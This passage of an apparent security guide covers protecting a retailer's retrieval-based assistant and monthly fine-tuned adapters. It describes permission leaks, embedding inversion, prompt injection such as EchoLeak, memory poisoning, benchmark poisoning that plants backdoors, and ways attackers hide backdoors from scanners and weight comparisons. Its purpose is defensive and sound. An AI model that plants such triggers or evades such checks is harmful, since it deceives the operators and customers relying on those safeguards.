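Search ranks passages by how close they are to the question, and closeness has nothing to do with permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state what a shared system should return for a question q from user u:

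{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}.

D is the set of documents, θ is the lowest acceptable relevance, and P is the rule that permits or denies access. Ordinary search applies only the relevance condition.

The two Red Hat engineers tested retrieval with and without a permission check, using 300 documents divided equally among three invented departments. They asked 300 questions that sought another department's documents, such as someone in finance asking for engineering documents. Without the check, 98 to 100 per cent of these questions retrieved at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the check was on. They also tried 90 questions with injected instructions, such as claims to be an administrator. Between 62 and 80 per cent of these retrieved another department's data without the check. None did with it, because the database enforces permissions without input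 from the model. The check added about 19 milliseconds to an answer that took several seconds.

The software should apply the permission rule during the search instead of afterwards. Suppose the software company that runs assistants for 20 shops keeps all their articles in one index, and the articles are similar. If the software fetches the 25 closest passages and then drops passages from the other 19 shops, it will have one or two left on average. In Arceo and Narsing's test, filtering afterwards leaked nothing, but the share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell from 100 per cent with 100 passages in the index to 1 per cent with 10,000. They recommend databases that can filter during the search.

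Their guarantee depends on every document being labeled with the right owner and on the login system identifying users correctly. It doesn't protect against someone who controls the server, or against leaks through clues such as response times. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) cites experiments on a shared service that recovered large parts of other users' queries, and notes that such leaks can occur without an explicit bug.

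Permissions can also disappear when software copies a document into an index. A file server records who may open a contract, but splitting the contract into 30 passages creates 30 new records. Unless the software attaches the access list to each one, the search system cannot identify them as confidential. Arceo and Narsing's design attaches the owner's details to every passage during indexing.

Even a correct copy of the permissions goes out of date. If the index updates its permissions every Sunday and an employee loses access to a contract on Monday, they can still read it through the assistant for six more days. Asking the source system for current permissions at each search prevents this delay but makes every answer depend on that system. If the system doesn't respond, the assistant should leave out the documents it couldn't check.

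Some assistants also follow links from one record to another, such as from an order to a supplier's contract. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permission at every step. The survey warns that access and privacy controls commonly reduce speed, usefulness or search quality.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who steals an embedding can often reconstruct the text behind it. A company might miss this risk and protect embeddings less than the text, because an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers. Vec2text, a method from 2023, trains one model to guess the text from the embedding. It then embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and uses a second model to correct the guess. It repeats these steps until the two embeddings stop getting closer. The attacker has to know which embedding model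 the company uses and be able to run their own text through it.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried vec2text on two commercial embedding models and an older open one, with up to five rounds of correction. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

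| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 |
| GTR-base | 14.8 | 11.1 |

In 2023, the strongest version of the attack recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts from their embeddings. The new study used different texts and a weaker search, so its lower figures don't show that embeddings have become safer. Preparing the attack on OpenAI's model took about 61 hours on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that needs no separate training for each embedding model, and advises companies not to store embeddings in databases they don't fully trust.

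This hardly matters for the retailer's help articles, which are public. It matters more for customers' questions, because many are about 60 to 80 characters long and the software embeds every one. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that repetitive phrasing may have made the health prompts easier to recover, and support questions are repetitive too. However, they didn't measure how often the method recovers names or numbers, which are harder to guess than standard phrases. The retailer should delete a question's embedding after the search, or protect it and delete it on the same date as the question.

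### Six controls, in order

The retailer should first allow only one program to write to the index, and that program should add passages only from articles that an author and a reviewer have signed. If content staff could write to the vector database directly, an attacker with one stolen password could insert a passage that belongs to no article. Each policy should have one current article, and the program should hold back any new article that gives a different price or deadline. The program can also cap how many of the five retrieved passages come from one contractor, so that nobody outside the content team can fill the whole input. A reviewer may still approve a plausible falsehood, and limiting write access can't protect free-text boxes in order records, because outsiders have to be able to fill them in.

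The second control is to check the user's permissions during each search. The check should run on the retailer's server, because someone could alter an app on their own phone to skip it. When several people will see the result, as in the shared writing tools that Bhatt and colleagues discuss, the software should retrieve only what all of them may read. The check doesn't help if the source system's permissions are wrong. It also can't stop an attack like EchoLeak, where the employee was allowed to read both the email and the private files.

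Third, every passage should have a label that names its source. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text in the model's input and instructing the model never to follow commands in it. This may reduce successful attacks, but the model can still follow the commands, and Dahal and Xiong's results show that a warning can backfire. Labels are more dependable when software uses them, for example to decide which actions to allow. The software, rather than the model, should also list an answer's sources, because EchoLeak made Copilot omit one. However, showing sources to customers also shows an attacker which texts rank highly. *ShieldRAG* describes an attack that uses ranked search results to train an imitation of the search system.

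The software company with 20 shops as tenants can give each shop its own index, so that a programmer who forgets a filter doesn't expose every shop's data at once. With thousands of small tenants, separate indexes may cost too much, and a filter inside the search is a reasonable substitute. In either case, the company also has to separate stored answers, logs and memory by tenant. These measures don't limit leaks between two people in the same tenant.

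The fifth control restricts what the assistant can do after reading untrusted text. It matters most against injection because it works even when the model obeys the attacker. Once text from anyone other than the customer or the content team enters a conversation, the software should block refunds, address changes and outgoing messages until the customer confirms them on a page that the model can't write to. The block should last for the rest of the conversation, because the text stays in the model's input. Answers should never load external images and should link only to a fixed list of the retailer's own pages. Approving whole domains is not enough, since the EchoLeak attack sent data out through a Microsoft service that forwarded requests. Customers will sometimes have to confirm harmless actions, and the assistant can still give false answers.

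Deleting an article should also remove its indexed copies and any stored answers based on it, so the software needs a table that links each article to them. To test this, an engineer can delete an article that contains an invented phrase and then search every store for that phrase. Memory is harder to clean, because an agent that acts on a planted note may write new notes about what it did. With A-MEM and the revised text, 63 per cent of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned notes retrieved at least one that the system had written after the original attack. Thirteen per cent retrieved only these later notes, so deleting the original would not have protected them. If the retailer adds memory, it should record which conversation produced each note and what the assistant had read by then, so that it can delete every note that followed from a bad one.

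## Testing, releasing and withdrawing a fine-tuned model

Screening misses some poisoned data, so the retailer should test each month's adapter before customers use it, monitor it after release, and keep an earlier version ready in case it has to withdraw the new one.

### Six checks before release

The tests should cover the complete assistant, with its search, permission checks and standing instructions, because an adapter that behaves well on its own may still follow an instruction in a retrieved passage. The release software should confirm that the adapter going live has the same hash as the one staff tested.

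| Check | What the retailer does | Reason to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Task quality | Asks 1,000 questions with known answers | Wrong prices, deadlines or policies |
| Comparison with the previous version | Puts the same questions to last month's adapter | The new adapter does clearly worse, overall or on one topic |
| Safety | Asks for harmful help, other customers' orders and exceptions to policy; plants instructions in test documents | It gives in more often than the old adapter, or reveals another customer's data even once |
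| Leakage | Runs extraction tests with planted secrets | The model reproduces a secret |
| Trigger search | Tries rare brands and phrases from the training set; compares the adapter with the original model | A change in behaviour that nobody can explain |
| Small release | Gives the adapter to 5 per cent of customers for a week | More complaints, or promises that break the returns policy |

Total scores can hide a fault in one topic. Suppose last month's adapter gets 930 of the 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 920. The new adapter fixes 30 old mistakes and makes 40 new ones. To judge whether this could be chance, McNemar's test looks only at the questions where the two differ:

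(40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 1.4.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so 1.4 is not concerning. But if 25 of the new mistakes and only 5 of the fixes concern refunds, the value for refunds is 20²/30 = 13.3, and the retailer should hold the release.

The small release exposes the adapter to questions that the testers didn't think of. Five per cent of customers have about 2,330 conversations in a week. If the adapter makes a mistake in one conversation in 1,000, the trial has a 90 per cent chance of including an example. If the mistake appears only when a customer mentions a brand that comes up in only four of the month's 200,000 conversations, the chance is about 5 per cent. Staff should read a sample of the answers as well as counting ratings, because trial users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

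### Why a pass can't rule out a backdoor

A test can find a backdoor only if one of the test inputs sets it off. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. The search may be easier than that. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

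*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites two attacks whose triggers aren't fixed strings. One spreads its trigger over a conversation in several short pieces. In the other, fine-tuning the model is the trigger, so a downloaded model could pass every test and turn harmful only after the retailer trained an adapter for it.

Scanners try to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner samples text from a model because the model may repeat a trigger it memorised during training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner does less well when the trigger is a topic or a way of speaking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the same kind of sampling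 on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to it.

The retailer can also compare its fine-tuned model with the original. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways to do this on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five kinds of backdoor. Their best method takes the difference between the two models' weights, which for a LoRA adapter is the product BA, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 set-ups, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten.

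But the researchers knew which word to look for. The retailer would have to read the lists without knowing, and an innocent support adapter would also put "refund" near the top. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The retailer would therefore need to test whether a suspicious word changes the assistant's replies.

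An attacker who controls the training can also evade these methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from methods that compare the models' outputs or internal activity by penalising changes on ordinary inputs, and from methods that compare weights by rearranging the model's internal units. No single method they tested resisted both techniques. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar result with two small models. Its method recovered part of the trigger from the weights for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had kept the backdoor out of the layers the method scans and disguised the gap this left.

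A customer who only writes messages can't use these tricks, so comparing models is more useful against poisoned conversations than against a malicious supplier. If the downloaded model already had a backdoor, the comparison wouldn't reveal it, because both models would have it. Theoretical work also shows that some backdoors can be made undetectable. The release record should therefore list the searches the retailer ran and their results, without certifying that the adapter has no backdoor.

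### Benchmarks as a source of poison

Attackers can also exploit test data. In their October study, Wu and colleagues showed how someone could poison a benchmark, or a dataset promoted as a way to improve scores on one. In their attack, BenchDoor, training on the poisoned data must both plant a backdoor in the model and raise its benchmark score, so that developers want to use the data.

The team trained adapters for two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks, and poisoned between 2 and 10 per cent of the examples, depending on the task. The first task was a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where changing the style of the option labels triggered the model to choose the first option. The second was to judge the mood of social media posts, where any text about AI made the model answer "negative". The third was to answer harmless questions on sensitive subjects,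 where the model learned to refuse questions on preventing self-harm or drug overdoses.

Each row of the table covers six runs, one for each combination of task and model. Gains are in percentage points and attack success rates in per cent.

| What the attacker controls | What the developer trains on | Benchmark gain | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | The training data | 2–37 | 92–100 |
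| Test data only | The test questions themselves | 19–53 | 87–100 |
| Test data only | Reworded test questions | 19–43 | 94–100 |
| Test data only | Reworded questions, minus any too similar to the test | 17–42 | 90–100 |
| Both | The training data | 15–47 | 82–100 |

In the first row, the benchmark was clean and the developer kept it separate from the training data, yet the score rose and the backdoor worked. In the last row, for two of the tasks, the attacker worded the instructions in both sets to hint at the right answer. The models learned the hint and scored at least 99 per cent.

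Rewording removed triggers made of rare or invisible characters, but it almost always kept the topic of AI because the topic is part of the meaning. A filter for unusual text caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned questions in the general knowledge task and none in the other two, because they read more smoothly than the clean ones.

The team ran each combination only once and didn't test whether developers would adopt the data. Still, the high success rates in all 30 runs are strong evidence that a better score doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. The retailer should write its own test questions, store them where the people who prepare training data can't read them, and never accept a dataset and the test used to recommend it from the same supplier. NSA, CISA and FBI also advise against any overlap between the training, development and evaluation sets.

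### Data drift after release

An assistant can get worse after release even if nobody changes its weights. NSA, CISA and FBI list three common causes of this drift. A system that supplies data to the model may change its format, such as switching from miles to kilometres. Completely new items may appear, or the relationship between inputs and correct outputs may change. For the retailer, these could be a new date format in the order database, a new range of products, and a new returns policy. The model's own answers can also change the data it later receives, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes. The retailer has this feedback loop because each month's adapter is trained on replies generated by an earlier one.

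One common measure of drift, the population stability index, compares the share of each topic before and now:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p),

where p is a topic's share in the reference month, q is its share in the current month, and Σ means adding up the results for all topics.

| Topic | Reference share, p | Current share, q | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 0.022 |
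| Returns | 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 0 |
| Product questions | 15 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.014 |
| Other | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.035 |
| Total | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 0.071 |

As a rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 is a small change and a total above 0.25 is a large one. The drift here is small, but the retailer should still find out why "other" has doubled.

The index can hardly detect poisoning. If an attacker added 100 conversations about returns to a set of 20,000, the share for returns would rise from 30 to about 30.3 per cent and the index would be about 0.00006. The agencies' rule of thumb that abrupt change points to an attack can also raise false alarms, since a sale or a courier strike can change customers' questions overnight.

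A more informative test is to ask the current adapter, the previous adapter and the original model the same recent questions, then compare each one's results with its own results on older questions.

| Result on recent questions | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| All three do worse | Drift, or a fault in the articles or order data that they share | Check recent changes to products, policies and databases |
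| Only the current adapter does worse | Its training data or settings | Withdraw it and examine its manifest |
| Both adapters do worse, but the original model doesn't | A fault from an earlier run | Test older adapters until the fault disappears |

Staff should also look at who is affected, because drift usually shows up across many customers, while an attack may involve a few linked accounts, one brand or one kind of promise. Whatever the cause, the retailer can monitor for specific harms, such as promises of refunds that its policy doesn't allow.

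Another kind of monitor reads the model's internal activity while it answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 and no information about the trigger. Researchers built the backdoors for the test, so the retailer could use such a probe as an extra alarm but shouldn't depend on it.

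### A bad source from March, found in June

Suppose the retailer buys 1,000 example conversations from a supplier and admits them to its fine-tuning data in March. In June, a customer mentions an obscure brand and the assistant promises a refund without requiring a return. An engineer repeats the question with other brands, gets normal answers, and traces the promise to 60 of the supplier's conversations.

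The manifests show that the March, April and June runs used the supplier's data and the May run did not. Which adapters are suspect depends on how the retailer trains them.

| Run | Used the source | If each adapter continues from the last | If each starts from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | No | Clean | Clean |
| March | Yes | Suspect | Suspect |
| April | Yes | Suspect | Suspect |
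| May | No | Suspect | Clean, unless its conversations carried the fault |
| June | Yes | Suspect | Suspect |

If each adapter is trained from the previous one, every version since March is suspect. To repair the damage, the retailer has to go back to February's adapter, the last clean one, and repeat four monthly runs without the source. It may not be able to, because under its retention limits the March training set is due for deletion two months after the March adapter was withdrawn, which is also in June.

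If each adapter starts from the base model, the retailer needs to retrain only June's adapter. It can leave March's and April's alone unless someone still uses a copy, for example on a partner's website. May's adapter needs checking because it was trained on April's conversations, and April's adapter may have made the false promise in some of them. The manifest should therefore also record which adapter wrote the replies. Until staff have searched May's training set for such promises, February's adapter is the safer choice under either design.

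The response then has six steps:

1. Stop automatic deletion, and save the logs, manifests, training sets and adapters where nobody can change them.
2. Ask the February adapter the question that exposed the fault. If it answers normally, put it back into service.
3. Block the supplier's whole delivery from future runs.
4. Search the answers given since March for similar promises, and contact the customers who received them.
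5. Retrain without the source, and repeat all six release checks with the discovered trigger added.
6. Find out why intake and screening missed the data, and tell the supplier and anyone else who received an affected adapter.

### Rollback, retraining, unlearning and backdoor removal

The retailer could deal with a bad adapter in four ways.

| Method | What it does | Strength of the evidence | Main drawback |
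|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores an adapter from before the fault | Strong, if the records are right | Loses later improvements |
| Retraining | Trains again without the bad source | Strong, if the source is fully identified | Needs the old data and a clean base model |
| Machine unlearning | Adjusts the weights to forget certain records | Weak for poison | The behaviour may remain or return |
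| Backdoor removal | Weakens hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger | Good in tests on small models | Some of the behaviour may remain |

Rollback is the fastest because the retailer only has to replace a small file, and the help articles still supply current prices and policies. But February's adapter may have been trained on data that customers have since had erased. Using it again would then undo the erasure, so the retailer should check the erasure requests first and use the old adapter only briefly.

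Researchers judge the other methods against retraining, which can take less computing if the data is already divided. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes SISA, which trains on separate portions of the data and saves the model along the way, so that a deletion means repeating only part of the training. The paper considers SISA impractical for large language models because of the computing and memory it needs. A variant trains a separate adapter on each portion and combines them. If the retailer had 20 such adapters and all the supplier's data was in one portion, it would have to retrain only one. The variant still uses a lot of memory and works poorly with large datasets, and the retailer's monthly training run is small enough to repeat in full anyway.

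Machine unlearning changes an existing model without a full retraining, but it does not work reliably. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term, cites a 2025 study in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour caused by poisoned examples, across several attacks and kinds of model. *SoK* (2025), a review, reports that forgotten content can return under hostile questioning or after further fine-tuning on harmless data. A company that continues training every month could therefore bring back content it had removed.

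Attackers can also misuse requests to have a model unlearn data. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes malicious requests designed to change a model's reasoning and answers when it unlearns the chosen data. The retailer should check who is making each request and whether the records are theirs, and test the model again after any unlearning.

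Models built for unlearning may do better. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that stores what is specific to each source in its own small set of units, which the operator can switch off later. The researchers treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source, and removing one closely matched retraining from scratch without it. The design has to be in place before training, so it can't be used to remove data from an ordinary adapter.

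For backdoor removal, Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper, weakened the hidden behaviour in two ways. They trained a second model on a small clean sample, normally 10 per cent of the training data, and merged it with the suspect one. In its simplest form, merging computes

θ_merged = tθ_clean + (1 − t)θ_suspect,

where θ stands for a model's weights and t sets the clean model's share. The team's default was a version that follows a curve between the two models. Their software also adds dictionary definitions of a few key words to each question, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

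They compared Lethe with eight other defences. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, in four of the tests.

| Model and task | Kind of trigger | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, sorting messages by emotion | Several words together | 100 | 100 | 3.1 |
| GPT2-XL, judging film reviews | Several words together | 100 | 100 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2, chat | A topic | 43 | 3 | 3 |
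| DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion weights), chat | Scenarios spread over several messages | 75 | 55 | 16 |

Lethe usually kept the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs, though accuracy fell from 93 to 79 per cent in one chat test. Training took 34 minutes for the first row, compared with 227 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. In the last row, another defence, CleanGen, did better, with a rate of 11 per cent.

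An attacker who prepared for Lethe could also keep more of the backdoor. When the attacker anticipated the merging, 15.3 per cent of attempts still succeeded according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 8.59 per cent. If each attempt has a 16 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who knows the trigger and can try ten times has about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

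The retailer therefore has little reason to use Lethe on its own adapter. If it has enough clean data to build the second model, it can probably retrain. Removal is more useful for a downloaded model that the retailer can't retrain from scratch, but replacing it with one from a better-documented supplier is safer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The retailer's assistant probably isn't high-risk, but the requirements would apply if the retailer used the same methods to rank job applications.

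The European Commission's online copy of the amended *Article 10* covers training, validation and testing data. A provider's data management must address where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how the data is prepared, such as by labelling and cleaning. The provider must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. For systems developed without training a model, these rules apply only to the testing data.

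The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and attacks on confidentiality. The article suggests backup or fail-safe plans, and a tested rollback would be one. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or name a test.

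*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The reason given is delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Systems already in use by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider that retrains every month should get advice on whether its updates count as a significant change.

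### Evidence to ask for in an audit

An auditor can learn more from records made during the work than from a policy document written for the audit.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation know its data? | Inventory of sources, with writers, readers and copies | Pick a real conversation and find every copy |
| What went into this adapter? | Signed manifest, intake log and supplier contracts | Recompute the hashes and compare them |
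| Did anyone look for poison and private data? | Results of screening and redaction, with error rates | Hand-check a random sample |
| Did the adapter pass its tests? | Full results, including failures and who accepted them | Rerun some tests on the live version |
| Is the test data independent? | Authors, access list and change history | Search the training set for test questions |
| Who looked for backdoors, and how? | Methods, phrases tried and known limits | Plant a harmless trigger in a trial adapter |
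| Does anyone watch the live system? | Drift figures, alarms and what staff did about them | Follow one alarm to its outcome |
| Can the organisation withdraw a model? | Date and duration of the last rollback drill | Watch staff do it again |
| Does deletion work? | Erasure requests, and the training runs they affected | Trace one request through every copy and adapter |

The auditor should also trace one case in each direction. Staff should be able to start from a live answer and name the adapter, its manifest, the sources it was trained on and the passages the assistant retrieved. They should also be able to start from a source admitted three months ago and list every adapter trained on it and everywhere those adapters still run. If this takes days, the retailer would take just as long to identify the adapters it must withdraw after an attack.
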